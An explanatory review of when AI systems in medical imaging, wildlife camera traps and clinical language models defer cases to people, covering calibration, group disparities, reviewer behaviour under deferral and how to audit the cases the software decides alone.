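In the third study, *Convolutional, State-Space and Transformer Liver-Tumor Segmentation Models Trained on Hepatocellular Carcinoma Fail*, Kutlu, Çolak and Akbulut (2026) trained three kinds of neural network to outline tumours on CT scans of the liver. They trained the networks on scans from 103 patients with treated liver cancer, then tested them on scans from 133 patients from elsewhere. They scored each outline from 0 (no overlap with the expert's outline) to 1 (a perfect match).

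On the larger outside set (118 patients), the best network averaged 0.37 and failed completely on 34. Deferring the 35 least confident scans raised the average to 0.52 and left six complete failures. Deferring half of the scans left no complete failures.

Deferral worked largely by taking patients with small tumours out of the AI's caseload. The deferred patients had a median tumour volume of 1.9 millilitres, compared with 27 for the others. About 2% of the training patients had less than 5 millilitres of tumour, but 31% of the 118 outside patients did. Kutlu and colleagues acknowledge that deferral sends patients with small tumours to a radiologist but doesn't make the AI better at handling them. That still helps a hospital, provided that the patients who should be deferred get low scores.

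These results may not hold in screening. In 22 of the 35 deferred scans, the network had outlined nothing. The researchers gave these empty results a confidence of zero, so they were deferred first. This was possible because every patient in the test had a tumour, so an empty result was obviously a failure. In a mostly healthy population, an empty result is also the correct output for a normal liver. A screening service would have to treat it as an all-clear or send nearly every healthy patient to a radiologist.

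A confidence score for a whole scan can also mislead when the patient has several tumours. The outside patients typically did, and the best network found only 3% of the tumours smaller than one millilitre. A high score on a scan with one large tumour is therefore weak evidence that the software found the small ones beside it.

One of the three networks, a transformer, also gave high scores to its worst failures. When it missed the tumour entirely, its highest score anywhere in the scan averaged 0.98, compared with 0.41 to 0.46 for the other two. In one patient it outlined the spleen instead. Deferring half of the scans raised its average performance only to 0.39, while the best network reached 0.63.

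Comparing the three networks would have missed many of the failures, because they tended to fail on the same patients. Averaging their outputs did no better than using the best network alone. Networks trained on the same scans have the same gaps, so their agreement is weak evidence that they are right.

### Hedgehogs that the software left blank

Empty results cause the same problem in wildlife surveys. In *Optimizing the Accuracy and Efficiency of Camera Trap Image Analysis*, Hitchcock, Tollington and colleagues (2026) tested UK Mammals, a British species model, on 234 camera-trap records, mostly from gardens around Chester. Of these, 177 were of hedgehogs, 49 of foxes and eight of badgers.

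At a threshold of 95%, sensitivity for hedgehogs was 0.12, so the model found about 21 of the 177. After the researchers retrained it with 2,341 more images, sensitivity rose to 0.30, or about 53 hedgehogs. Lowering the threshold to 65% raised the retrained model's sensitivity to only 0.44.

Every hedgehog label was right, at every threshold and both before and after retraining, but a survey that relied only on the model's confident labels would still have missed most of its hedgehogs. When the model missed a hedgehog, it usually detected no animal and marked the image as blank. It rarely mistook the hedgehog for another animal. An image marked as blank has no species label, so it has no species score to compare with a threshold.

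How a project handles the blanks therefore matters more than where it sets the threshold. If it discards them, the hedgehogs disappear from its data. Hitchcock and colleagues recommend first running MegaDetector at a low threshold to remove the images that are really empty. A person should then check every image that the species model leaves blank and every label with a low score. This protects the data, but in a survey full of hedgehogs, people would still have to do most of the work.

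### Whether camera-trap scores mean what they say

Ecologists often read a score of 0.9 as a 90% chance that the label is right. Dussert, Chamaillé-Jammes and colleagues (2023) tested that interpretation in *Beyond accuracy*. They trained five kinds of network on European photographs and ran them on three surveys from the Pyrenees, the Alps and northern Portugal, none of which had supplied training images.

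Their measure was the expected calibration error. It sorts the predictions into bands by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and actual accuracy in each band, and averages the gaps, giving more weight to bands with more photographs:

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

Here n_b is the number of photographs in band b and N is the total. Suppose the AI gives 800 photographs a confidence score of 95% and labels 93% of them correctly. It gives the other 200 a score of 70% and labels 60% of them correctly. The error is 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 10, or 3.6 percentage points.

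On the Portuguese photographs, the error ranged from 2.4% for the best network to 34.3% for a small network of a type that can run inside a camera. The more accurate networks were also better calibrated. The networks were mostly overconfident, and applying the same correction to all three surveys cut the error by 38% on average. The researchers conclude that these models can be very well calibrated with the right methods. That is fair for their best network, but they chose the correction using the correct answers from the same three surveys, and a new project would not have such answers for its own photographs.

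Other models are underconfident. *DeepForestVisionV2* (2026) reports a calibration error of 0.17 on videos from Uganda, where the model was usually right more often than its scores implied. Underconfidence is safer than overconfidence because it sends more cases to people, but it wastes their time on cases that the software would have got right. *Uncertainty Calibration of Multi-Label Bird Sound Classifiers* (2025) reports that calibration varies so much between settings that a threshold chosen for one may not work in another.

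Software can also be well calibrated on average and still mislabel every photograph of a rare species. Suppose it gives 1,000 photographs a score of 95% each. In 980 of them the animal is common, and the label is right 97% of the time. The other 20 show a rare cat, and the software gets every one wrong. About 950 of the 1,000 labels are right, which matches the 95% score.

### Where confident errors come from

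A network learns whatever features separate the labels in its training images, whether or not they belong to the animal or the disease. A camera trap photographs the same background for months. If most of the badgers in the training set walked past one stone wall, the network can use the wall to predict "badger". *Democratising Camera Trap AI* (2026) remarks that such models "learn the cameras as much as the animals". *Standing on Open Shoulders* (2026) cites Beery, Van Horn and Perona, who found that, largely for this reason, tests on new photographs from the training cameras greatly overstate accuracy at new locations.

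The confidence score measures how well an image fits the patterns in the training set, not whether those patterns still apply at a new site. The score is low when the clues in an image are weak or conflict, but it can be high when the clues are misleading. For example, a model that has learned to associate a wall with badgers may be confident that a fox beside a similar wall is a badger.

The AI misidentifies rare species for a related reason. From only a few examples, the network learns little about what distinguishes a rare species, while the training images show its common relatives in many postures and lighting conditions. A new image of the rare animal then looks more like one of those relatives than like the few examples of its own species, so the network can give the wrong species a high score. Small liver tumours were similarly rare in the training scans, and the competing answer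 was "no tumour".

A new scanner changes the sharpness, contrast or noise of every image. If that blurs the faint signs of disease, the image looks more like a normal one, so the software can miss the disease and still be confident. The endoscopy result fits this, since sensitivity fell much further than specificity.

*SatoyamaCT* (Inoshita, Hisayama and colleagues, 2026) shows how far deferral can make up for poor accuracy at a difficult site. The Japanese study's dataset has 12,642 images of animals from three farming regions, mostly taken at night in infrared. In the hardest region, Wakayama, the software was right 59.3% of the time, and four different networks had similar trouble there. Accuracy rose to 81.5% on the half of the images where the software was more confident. For every 100 images, people would have to label the other 50, and the software would have got about 31 of those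 wrong. But about nine of the 50 labels that nobody checked would also be wrong. The software was also worse in Wakayama at recognising that an animal was outside its list of species.

*SpatialUQ* (2026) proposes a way to score the uncertainty of chest X-ray software without access to the model's internals. It advises against relying on the score for small, localised abnormalities such as nodules, or when the new images differ greatly from the training images, which are two of the situations where a hospital would most want such a score.

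### When deferral widens the gap between groups

Confident errors may also fall mainly on one group of patients. In *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) compared accuracy before and after models withheld their least confident predictions on five datasets of images and text. Average accuracy rose on all five, but the group with the lowest initial accuracy gained less than the others or nothing. On a dataset of celebrity photographs, that group's accuracy fell as the model withheld more predictions.

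One medical example is pleural effusion, a build-up of fluid around the lungs. Doctors often drain the fluid through a chest tube, which is easy to see on an X-ray, so a network can learn to detect the tube instead of the fluid. It then fails on patients who have fluid but no tube. These patients matter most, because many have not yet been diagnosed or treated.

To explain the pattern, Jones and colleagues give each case a margin, which equals the confidence if the prediction is right and minus the confidence if it is wrong. A threshold withholds predictions with margins near zero, whether right or wrong. Whether accuracy rises depends on the mix of confident correct predictions and confident errors that remains, and for the worst-served groups there are many confident errors.

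An invented example with 1,000 patients shows the effect:

| | Right, confident | Right, unsure | Wrong, unsure | Wrong, confident | Accuracy before | Accuracy after deferral |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fluid, no tube | 30 | 20 | 10 | 40 | 50% | 43% |
| Everyone else | 700 | 110 | 70 | 20 | 90% | 97% |
| All patients | 730 | 130 | 80 | 60 | 86% | 92% |

Deferring the unsure cases removes more correct answers than errors in the first group, so accuracy in that group falls. Overall accuracy still rises because the group is small. A hospital that looked only at the bottom row would therefore miss the first group's decline.

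Jones and colleagues also proved that if a group's margins form a symmetrical bell curve, withholding improves the group's accuracy when the model starts out right more than half the time, and worsens it when the model starts out wrong more than half the time. Real groups are less regular, and on the chest X-rays, accuracy in the worst group sometimes rose and sometimes fell as coverage shrank. In a language task, halving coverage raised accuracy in the worst group from 65% to 75% and in the next-worst from 77% to 95%, which widened the gap between them.

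The most effective remedy found was to train models to do well on the group where they perform worst, instead of on average. Withholding uncertain predictions then improved accuracy for every group. This training requires data that record which group each case belongs to, and such labels are not always available.

Groups can differ in how often their cases are sent to people, as well as in the errors they face. *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) points out that predictions tend to be more uncertain for groups with little training data, so an uncertainty threshold sends more of their cases to people. This may protect those patients if the people reviewing their cases are accurate, or it may only make them wait longer.

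*Race and gender differences in medical imaging models arise at the shared decision threshold* (2026) analysed 702,206 X-rays, skin images and retinal photographs. Within a single hospital, chest X-ray models ranked patients about equally well in every racial group, but their false positive rates differed between groups when every group had the same threshold. If a scheme clears patients with low scores, the same score may therefore carry a different risk in each group. Separate thresholds could correct that, as they do for species of fish, but a hospital would have to record each patient's race and justify treating equal scores differently. The study did not test deferral. *People-Centred Medical Image Analysis via Fairness-Aware Human-AI Cooperation* (2026) notes that existing benchmarks test fairness and deferral separately, so there is little evidence on whether chest X-ray software widens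 these gaps when it defers in practice.

### Language models that answer too soon

Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, can decline a question in words, so in principle they don't need a numerical threshold. In *Knowing When to Abstain*, Machcha, Yerra and colleagues (2026) tested whether these models decline when they should, using multiple-choice questions from medical exams. The researchers removed details essential to the answer and added an option to abstain. People then reviewed a sample and judged abstaining the right choice in 78% of cases.

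The model abstained in only 13% of the cases where the reviewers thought it should. When it did abstain, they agreed 71% of the time. These percentages are rough, since they would fit a sample as small as 49 questions with seven abstentions. Still, unnecessary abstentions were rare, and the main problem for deferral is the large share of cases the model answered when the reviewers thought it should have abstained.

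Using larger models or telling models to reason step by step barely helped. Turning on the built-in reasoning mode in one family of models made them slightly more accurate and slightly less likely to abstain. Explicitly offering the option to abstain had a larger effect than removing the information, which suggests that a service should at least include that option in the prompt. The models tested date from the time of GPT-4.1, several generations behind the current ones.

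Ge, Cortez and Alemzadeh (November 2026), in *DoC*, tested newer models on a more realistic task. The model reads a transcript of a medical conversation, two utterances at a time, and at each step either names a diagnosis or waits for more evidence. When it waits, it keeps reading instead of passing the case to a person, but as with deferral, it must judge whether it knows enough to answer. One test used 60 simulated emergency calls, and the other used 69 interviews in which a doctor takes a patient's history.

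The researchers made the model give a diagnosis at every step to see whether it would have been right. They counted a decision as good if the model waited when its forced diagnosis was wrong or committed to a correct one.

| | Emergency: first diagnosis right | Emergency: good decisions | Interviews: first diagnosis right | Interviews: good decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 82.8% | 77.7% | 53.6% | 56.4% |
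| GPT-6 Sol | 75.0% | 75.8% | 48.8% | 57.4% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, untrained | 10.6% | 50.3% | 15.9% | 43.8% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, trained to wait (DoC) | 76.7% | 79.3% | 51.2% | 61.8% |

Tossing a coin at each step would give 50% good decisions. The two large models did much better than that on the emergency calls but only slightly better on the interviews, where diagnosis was harder and a reliable signal was most needed. Ge and colleagues ran both models with reasoning turned off, and newer versions have since appeared, so the figures probably understate what the best current systems can do.

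The last row is more encouraging. After training, Qwen3-1.7B, a tiny model by current standards, judged when to give a diagnosis better than either large model. The training rewarded a correct first diagnosis with 1 point, deducted 4.5 for a wrong one, and deducted 1.5 for never giving one. Based on these scores alone, Chow's rule is to name a diagnosis once its probability exceeds about 55%, because the expected score at that point, 1 × 0.55 − 4.5 × 0.45, is about −1.5, the same as for never giving one. A hospital that wanted fewer confident mistakes could raise the penalty for a wrong diagnosis, but the model would then answer later.

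An emergency medical technician reviewed the trained model's 60 emergency cases and rated its conduct helpful in 35, neutral in five and harmful in 20. The most common complaint was a wrong diagnosis. One reviewer's opinion of simulated calls is weak evidence, but a third is a high share of harmful cases for a model whose training was meant to teach it when to hold back.

### Auditing the cases that nobody reads

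To find out how many of its software's confident predictions are wrong, a hospital has to draw a random sample of the cases the software decided and have people examine them. It can't get this number from these studies, which were done elsewhere, or from its deferred cases, which don't include the confident predictions.

The sample must cover the whole range of scores, because some errors score high, as the transformer's did at 0.98. Checking only the cases just above the threshold would find more errors per hour but would miss these. Readers should not know which cases come from the audit, since knowing that the software had labeled a case "normal" might make them less watchful. The auditors can hide this by mixing the sample into the ordinary queue. Readers miss disease too, so for cancer screening the audit should also count interval cancers among the women whose exams the software cleared.

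Rare errors require large samples. If one cleared exam in 1,800 hides a cancer, as in Córdoba, the chance that a sample of n exams contains at least one is

1 − (1 − 1/1,800)ⁿ

If the AI is wrong on about one exam in 1,800, an audit of 1,000 exams has a 43% chance of finding at least one error, and it takes about 5,400 exams to raise that chance to 95%. An audit of 1,000 exams that finds no errors rules out, with 95% confidence, only error rates above about one in 330. An audit of that size would be enough to expose a failure like the one on endoscopy images, but not to show that a screening programme's error rate is as low as Córdoba's.

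Problems are harder to detect in subgroups. If 5% of the women belong to some minority, a random sample of 5,400 exams will include about 270 of theirs, too few to detect anything but a very large problem. The auditors can examine a larger share of that group's exams and give each one less weight in the overall figure. They should do the same for each new scanner and publish the results separately, because pooling them would hide one faulty machine, just as average accuracy hid the results for patients without chest tubes.

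A small clinic may never clear enough patients for a useful audit. It can begin by running the software on stored images of confirmed disease from its own equipment. If the software clears none of 100 such cases, it probably clears fewer than 3% of similar ones. This test leaves out disease that the clinic's doctors have never found, so it cannot replace the audit.

Wildlife projects can audit their data more easily, since they keep the photographs and have no patients to trace. But they need to sample the images the AI marked as blank as well as those it labelled with an animal. In the Chester gardens, an audit of the images labelled "hedgehog" would have found no errors.

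## Whether people decide handed-over cases as well as expected

Deferral raises accuracy only if people decide the deferred cases more accurately than the AI. Most estimates of whether they do are based on old records, as CoDoC's was, and assume that people would decide as they did before. *Can we reduce the workload of mammographic screening* (2019) states this assumption when it estimates that, if radiologists skipped the exams with the lowest AI scores, they would tell cancers from healthy breasts just as well in the remaining exams, "assuming invariance of reader behavior".

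That behaviour could change for at least two reasons. People who receive a deferred case may know that software passed it on, and may see the software's prediction. They also no longer see the usual mix of cases, because the software handles the easy ones. Researchers have tested both changes, mostly in experiments with old cases.

### Four messages about deferred photographs

Bondi and colleagues studied the first change with photographs from Snapshot Serengeti. Their AI, a group of networks, scores each photograph from 0 to 1 for how likely it is to show an animal, and a person decides if the score falls between two thresholds. The researchers tried pairs of thresholds on a grid and looked for the pair that made the AI and person most accurate together at an acceptable deferral rate, weighting sensitivity and specificity equally.

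The researchers chose to defer 1% of photographs. By their estimate, a project that collects about 109,000 photographs a month would then have about 1,000 to review, which would take at most 3 hours instead of 302. The 302-hour figure is too high because it is based on ten seconds per photograph, although the researchers say an easy one takes one second. If only the deferred photographs are difficult, a person could review all 109,000 in about 33 hours. Deferral would still save nine-tenths of the time, but that is about 30 hours a month instead of about 300.

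The researchers then recruited 198 people online in Britain and the United States. After training with ten examples, each person judged 80 deferred photographs, 20 with each of four messages. The photographs appeared in four random arrangements, so different people saw the same photograph with different messages.

| What the participant saw | Photographs judged correctly |
|---|---|
| No message | 58.4% |
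| A note that the AI had deferred | 61.9% |
| The AI's prediction | about 56.4% |
| Both the note and the prediction | about 58.9% |

(The last two figures follow from averages that Bondi and colleagues report.)

Guessing would give 50% accuracy, so the photographs were very hard. Telling participants that the AI had deferred raised their accuracy by 3.5 percentage points. Bondi and colleagues suspect that participants took this as a sign that the photograph was difficult and concentrated harder, but the study did not record how long they spent on each one.

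If that explanation is right, the benefit may fade in practice. The note appeared on only half of the photographs, and the researchers did not tell participants that the AI had deferred all 80. In a real queue, every deferred photograph could carry the note, and people are unlikely to keep up the extra concentration all day.

### Why the AI's prediction made people worse

Participants agreed with the AI 8 percentage points more often on average when they could see its answer. The increase was 11.6 points when they were unsure of their own judgement and 4.5 points when they were confident. Seeing the answer raised their accuracy by 5.1 points on photographs the AI got right, but lowered it by 8.7 points on those it got wrong.

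The AI's wrong predictions were about as persuasive as its right ones. In both cases, about one in six of the participants who would have disagreed with the AI switched to its answer. But more participants could be misled than corrected. People and the AI tended to fail on the same photographs. Without seeing the AI's answer, participants were right 66.3% of the time where the AI was right and only 50.5% of the time where it was wrong. A wrong prediction could therefore mislead about half of the participants, while a right one could correct only about a third.

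The result also depends on how the researchers chose the photographs. *Human-AI Collaboration for Conservation*, a set of slides by the study's first author, Bondi-Kelly, lists 20 photographs of animals that the AI had found, 20 of animals that it had missed, 20 empty photographs that it had labelled correctly and 20 that it had mistaken for animals. The AI was therefore right on half of the photographs in the study, but it was right on 57.7% of all those the system deferred. If the study had matched that 57.7%, the gains and losses above would nearly cancel out, and showing the prediction alone would lower accuracy by about 0.7 points instead of about 2. Showing the AI's answer would raise accuracy if the AI were right on more than 63% of deferred photographs.

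In a medical pilot study reported in *Trustworthy and Practical AI for Healthcare* (2024), by contrast, every participant became more accurate when a large language model offered guidance on the cases it deferred. If they disagreed with the model at first, the guidance tended to lead them to the correct answer, even when the model was wrong. A bare message such as "no animal present" could not do this because it gives a person nothing to check. The pilot is a reason to test fuller explanations on deferred cases, but it is too early to expect them to work everywhere. Bondi and colleagues also doubt that their results on the four messages will hold for other images, other uses of AI or people with more expertise.

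### How much reviewers can add at a 1% deferral rate

Reviewers could not have changed the Serengeti results much, however they responded to the messages. The system deferred 1,297 of about 150,000 test photographs, and the AI was right on 97.8% of the rest. If the AI had decided the deferred photographs too, it would have got about 550 of them wrong. Perfect reviewers would correct these errors, raising overall accuracy by about 0.4 percentage points to 97.8%. About 3,300 errors would remain among the photographs that nobody reviewed.

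The people in the experiment made many mistakes. If they did as well on all the deferred photographs as on the 80 in the test, after adjusting for how often the AI was right, they would get about 60% right without any message. The AI gets 57.7% right, so their work would add only about 25 correct labels to a collection of 150,000. The message about deferral might add another 45.

These estimates may understate how well experienced reviewers do. The participants were new to camera-trap photographs, and an ecologist might be better at identifying a dark shape on the horizon. Two experts who work with Serengeti images took the same test, and the note about deferral helped both, but two people are too few to show how experts compare with beginners.

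The labels treated as correct may also be less reliable for these photographs than for most. One label often covers all three photographs in a capture, so the last one may be labeled as showing an animal that has already left the frame. Bondi and colleagues found only three such mistakes in a random sample of 400. But a photograph mislabeled this way would tend to look like an AI error, and the researchers deliberately filled half of their test with AI errors.

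A project could give its reviewers more influence by deferring more photographs, but the added ones would be easier for the AI, so reviewers would have less to correct in each.

### Deferring the images that people are good at

People do much better if the system chooses images that suit them. Hemmer, Westphal and colleagues (2023), in *Human-AI Collaboration*, used photographs of everyday things, such as bears and boats, distorted to make them hard to recognise. The system used a form of learning to defer, passing an image to a person if a network that predicted people's success was more confident than the network that named the object.

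The researchers divided 196 people into three groups, and each person labelled 20 images. People who received deferred images got 84.5% right if they knew the images were deferred and 83.7% right if they didn't. People who received randomly chosen images got 67.1% right. The AI would have got only 60% of the deferred images right, more than 20 points below the people who labelled them. Together, the AI and the people who knew about the deferral reached 80.0% accuracy, compared with 75.8% for the AI alone.

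If the designers had used only people's average accuracy from old records, they would have underestimated the gain from deferral here. An average of 67% would have suggested a gain of seven points on each deferred image instead of more than 20. On the Serengeti photographs, the same method would have overestimated people's accuracy on deferred cases, because volunteers were right on 96.1% of ordinary photographs and the people in the experiment were right on about 60% of deferred ones. A replay avoids this mistake if it looks up people's answers to the same images, as CoDoC did. It still cannot show how people respond to being told about the deferral or to an unusual queue.

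In this experiment, being told about the deferral made almost no difference. Participants were also more satisfied and more confident in their ability to do the task when they received deferred images. Hemmer and colleagues conclude that deferral improved performance partly by raising confidence. But they measured confidence after the task, so participants may have become more confident because they noticed that they could recognise most of the images.

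The results of the two image experiments differ mainly because the systems deferred different kinds of images. The Serengeti system used only the AI's score and passed on photographs that were hard for both the AI and people. The other system looked for images that were hard for the AI but easy for people. Such images may be rarer in medicine, since a faint tumour is hard for both to see.

### Clinicians told that "the model defers to you"

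One medical image can also raise several questions, and an AI may be sure about some and unsure about others. In a study revised in 2026, Jabbour and colleagues tested what happens when the AI answers only some of them. They recruited 259 clinicians from nine American states. Of these, 191 were physicians, and most of the others were physician assistants or nurse practitioners. The clinicians read descriptions of real patients with acute respiratory failure, in which the lungs cannot supply enough oxygen or clear enough carbon dioxide.

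The condition has three common causes, each with a standard treatment: antibiotics for pneumonia, diuretics for heart failure and steroids for chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. A patient can have any combination of the three, or none. The clinicians judged how likely each cause was and chose treatments. At least four physicians had reviewed each patient's full record to establish the true diagnoses.

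Each clinician first treated three patients without AI and then six with it. For those six, the researchers randomly assigned 125 clinicians to see the AI's score for every cause. The other 134 saw the same display, except that "the model **defers** to you" replaced the scores the AI had got wrong. This group had to confirm, before continuing, that the message did not mean the AI had ruled the condition out.

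The researchers used the true diagnoses to decide which predictions to withhold. They withheld every wrong prediction and a few correct ones, so about 11% of the withheld predictions were correct. A real system would have to choose using only its own uncertainty, so it would withhold more correct predictions and show some wrong ones. The experiment therefore tests how clinicians behave when the choice of what to withhold is almost perfect.

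These are the results for the predictions that the AI mostly had wrong:

| | No AI | Wrong predictions shown | Wrong predictions withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Unneeded treatments given | 40% | 55% | 41% |
| Needed treatments missed | 31% | 41% | 42% |

(Each row comes from a separate statistical model, so the percentages do not combine exactly.)

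Wrong predictions clearly reduced clinicians' accuracy, from 62% without AI to 50%. Withholding those predictions raised it to 55%. The remaining seven-point gap could be due to chance, so the study does not show that clinicians were less accurate overall with predictions withheld than without AI.

The change in the type of error is better established. Clinicians who saw the message gave unneeded treatments about as often as they had without AI, but they missed 42% of needed treatments instead of 31%, a statistically significant difference. Missed treatments were just as common when clinicians saw the wrong predictions instead of the message. Jabbour and colleagues consider the increase in missed treatments a serious drawback because failing to treat these patients may do more harm than unnecessary treatment.

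### Why clinicians missed more treatments

Jabbour and colleagues suggest two explanations. Clinicians may have read "defers" as a hint that the patient did not have the condition, even though they had confirmed that it didn't mean this. Or the scores the AI did show may have drawn their attention. If the display shows that heart failure is likely and gives no score for pneumonia, heart failure comes to mind more easily.

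The first explanation fits the results only partly. Clinicians who took the message as a "no" should have given fewer treatments of every kind, including unneeded ones, but the rate of unneeded treatments did not change. The estimates are too imprecise to rule the explanation out, since the 41% rate has a confidence interval from 19% to 68%. False positives in the clinicians' diagnoses, unlike those in their treatments, fell slightly below the level without AI.

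The order of the cases may also have contributed. Every clinician treated the patients without AI first, so anything that changed over the course of the survey, such as tiredness, would look like an effect of the AI. Missed treatments rose by nearly the same amount in both groups, as they would if clinicians had become less thorough. The comparison between the two groups avoids this problem because the researchers assigned clinicians to them randomly.

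Experience with decision support tools may reduce the problem. Among the 181 clinicians who had never used one, missed treatments rose from 30% to 43% when the AI withheld predictions. Among the 78 who had, they rose only from 35% to 37%. Jabbour and colleagues present this comparison as exploratory and did not test whether the difference between the groups could be due to chance. The experienced group was also older and included more men and more physicians. The survey asked about "a clinical decision support tool", a term that also covers software much simpler than AI. Even so, a hospital could reasonably let its staff practise with deferred cases before they use such an AI with patients.

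Practice in a survey cannot remove the limits of written cases. A clinician at a bedside can examine the patient again, order another test or ask a colleague, and will probably feel more pressure to get the answer right. The clinicians in the study spent a median of about 20 minutes in total on the nine patients and received a $50 gift card.

### How the two experiments fit together

In both the Serengeti and hospital experiments, people did better when they did not see a wrong prediction. On Serengeti photographs that the AI got wrong, participants who saw only its prediction were right 41.9% of the time, compared with 50.6% under the other three messages. A notice that the AI had deferred raised accuracy on photographs, but clinicians who saw such a notice missed more treatments than they had without AI.

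Part of the difference comes from what each team compared. The clinicians' baseline was work without AI. The Serengeti participants judged photographs without a message in the same session as photographs with one, so they knew throughout that an AI was involved. If its presence made them less careful in general, the experiment could not have detected that effect. The researchers also reported overall accuracy on equal numbers of empty and occupied photographs. Accuracy would still have risen if the notice had made people miss more animals, as long as false alarms fell by a larger number.

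Jabbour and colleagues attribute the contrast to the number of questions the AI handles in each case. For a Serengeti photograph, it has one question, which it either answers or passes to a person. For a patient with respiratory failure it has three, and if it withholds one score, the gap beside the other two can look like an answer. This explanation is plausible, but these two studies can't confirm it because they also differ in their participants, their subject and how often the withheld predictions were wrong. A direct test would give the same clinicians some patients for whom the AI withholds one score and others for whom it withholds all three.

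Until someone runs that test, the hospital results are a warning mainly about software that reports several findings on one scan. A breast-screening programme that hands the whole exam over to a person and shows no scores leaves no such gap.

Withholding some answers can also affect how people treat the answers they do receive. In *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026) asked people to make a series of personal finance decisions. Some received AI advice on every decision, and others received it on only a random selection. The advice was always sound. People who considered themselves experts accepted more of the advice they received when some was withheld, apparently because they had fewer disagreements to think through. People who did not consider themselves experts tended to accept less. The result suggests that the same message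 will not suit every member of a team, although self-declared experts in an online study may not resemble radiologists.

### When every case in the queue looks suspicious

Deferral also changes the mix of cases people see. In Córdoba, one in 47 of the exams that the AI passed to radiologists had a cancer, compared with about one in 120 of all exams. Radiologists who see cancer more often may become more willing to call an exam suspicious.

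Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, measured this with breast radiologists at an American hospital. Over nine months, they slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into the hospital's ordinary screening work, gradually enough that cancers still made up only about 1% of what the radiologists read. Later, six of the 14 radiologists read all 100 in one session of about three hours.

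The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers in ordinary work, but only 12% in a later session where half of the mammograms had cancer. Seven of the 15 cancers missed in ordinary work were found by all six radiologists in the later session. False alarms rose from 20% to 27%, though the difference could be due to chance.

The radiologists knew that the second session was an experiment, which could have changed their behaviour in other ways. Evans and colleagues doubt that the radiologists tried harder when no patient's health was at stake. But radiologists in an experiment also have no reason to worry about recalling a healthy woman, and that alone could make them more willing to report a cancer.

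A Swedish study, *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* (Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand, 2024), found a similar rise in sensitivity but a much larger rise in false positives. Three breast radiologists read old screening mammograms from 758 women, half of whom had cancer. The radiologists worked as in ordinary double reading but did not know the proportion of cancers. They later read the same mammograms again with help from an AI.

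| | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Original screening | 61% | 98% |
| Half of exams with cancer, no AI | 81% | 67% |
| Half of exams with cancer, AI support | 75% | 86% |

Al-Bazzaz and colleagues believe that the radiologists gradually noticed how common cancer was and unconsciously lowered their standard for calling an exam suspicious. The change in caseload cannot explain the whole difference, because other radiologists had done the original readings and could look at a woman's medical history, which helps them dismiss a harmless lump.

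The difference in accuracy still matters a great deal. Suppose a programme defers 1,000 exams, 20 of them with cancer. At the accuracy of the original screening, radiologists would find 12 of the cancers and recall about 20 healthy women. At the accuracy in the second row, they would find 16 and recall about 320. A simulation based on old records would show neither increase.

A deferral queue is unlikely to change readers as much as the two experiments did, because half of the exams in those experiments had cancer, compared with about 2% in Córdoba's queue, which is much closer to ordinary screening. Rarity generally affects visual search when targets appear in no more than about a tenth of the images, so radiologists reading such a queue could still miss cancers because they are rare. The increase in the share of exams with cancer would matter more if the software used a stricter rule, such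 as passing on only a few per cent of exams.

Having more cancers in the queue also does not necessarily improve judgement. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (2016) tested adding artificial targets to a simulated screening task to keep people alert. Participants found more of the targets, but in one experiment false alarms almost tripled, to 20%. People had become more willing to say "yes" but no better at distinguishing images with targets from images without them.

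### What reviewers expect to see

Pesenti, Teso and colleagues (2026), in *Too Much of the Same*, found that three common deferral methods send people too large a share of the cases from whichever class was rare in training. They tested the methods on chest X-rays, where about 3% of the training images showed a pneumothorax, or collapsed lung. When the methods deferred a tenth of all images, they deferred 38% to 48% of those with a collapsed lung.

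The researchers then asked 226 people to sort 150 deferred images of galaxies into smooth and not smooth. Half of the galaxies were smooth for some people, and 90% or 10% were smooth for others. Nobody told the participants the proportions or whether their answers were right.

People classified smooth galaxies correctly 72% of the time when these made up half of the queue, 62% when they made up nine-tenths and 79% when they made up a tenth. Accuracy on the other type also fell as it became more common. Overall, people got 75% right with the balanced queue and about 65% with either lopsided one. In the lopsided queues, the longer people had repeated an answer, the more likely they were to be wrong when they changed it. Pesenti and colleagues compare these people to students who start to doubt themselves after ticking "B" five times in a row.

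People sorting galaxies gave the rarer answer too often, whereas people reading mammograms missed cancers more often when they were rare. Both findings fit if people's answers lean towards the proportions they expect. Radiologists know from experience that almost every screening exam is normal, so they hesitate to report a cancer. The people sorting galaxies had no such experience and may have expected about half of each type. The tasks also differ because radiologists have to find a small tumour, while a galaxy is in plain view.

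If this reading is right, a service should tell reviewers what mix of cases it sends them. Pesenti and colleagues suggest warning people that the deferred cases may be unevenly mixed. Knowing that one in 47 deferred exams has a cancer would guide a radiologist better than her memory of ordinary screening or a vague sense that the software sends only worrying exams. Nobody in these experiments received such information, so its effect is unknown.

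### What a live trial would need to measure

Screening programmes that already use AI to sort exams provide some evidence. RSNA's *AI Screening Assistance Could Safely Alleviate a Third of Radiologists Mammography Workload* describes breast screening in the Capital Region of Denmark, where AI selected about 70% of exams for a single reading. Radiologists double-read the rest, with suspicious areas marked by the AI. After AI was introduced, cancer detection rose from 0.70% to 0.82% of women, and false positives fell from 2.39% to 1.63%.

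False positives fell even though the radiologists knew which exams the AI considered risky, so concentrating the suspicious cases did not cause a surge of false alarms in this programme. The AI's marks may have helped, as they did in the Swedish experiment, where AI support raised specificity from 67% to 86%. But the figures compare two different periods and cover all women screened, not just those with high scores, so we cannot tell from them whether radiologists judged the suspicious exams better or worse than they would have in an ordinary queue.

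The Córdoba trial came closer, because it compared two readings of the same exams. But the radiologists whose queue had changed could also see the AI's findings, so the trial cannot separate the effect of the changed queue from the effect of seeing those findings.

To separate them, a trial would send each deferred exam to two sets of radiologists. One would read it in a queue of deferred exams and the other among ordinary exams, and neither would see the AI's findings. The trial would report sensitivity and specificity on the deferred exams alone. It could also randomize whether readers are told why they received an exam. Follow-up would need to include interval cancers.

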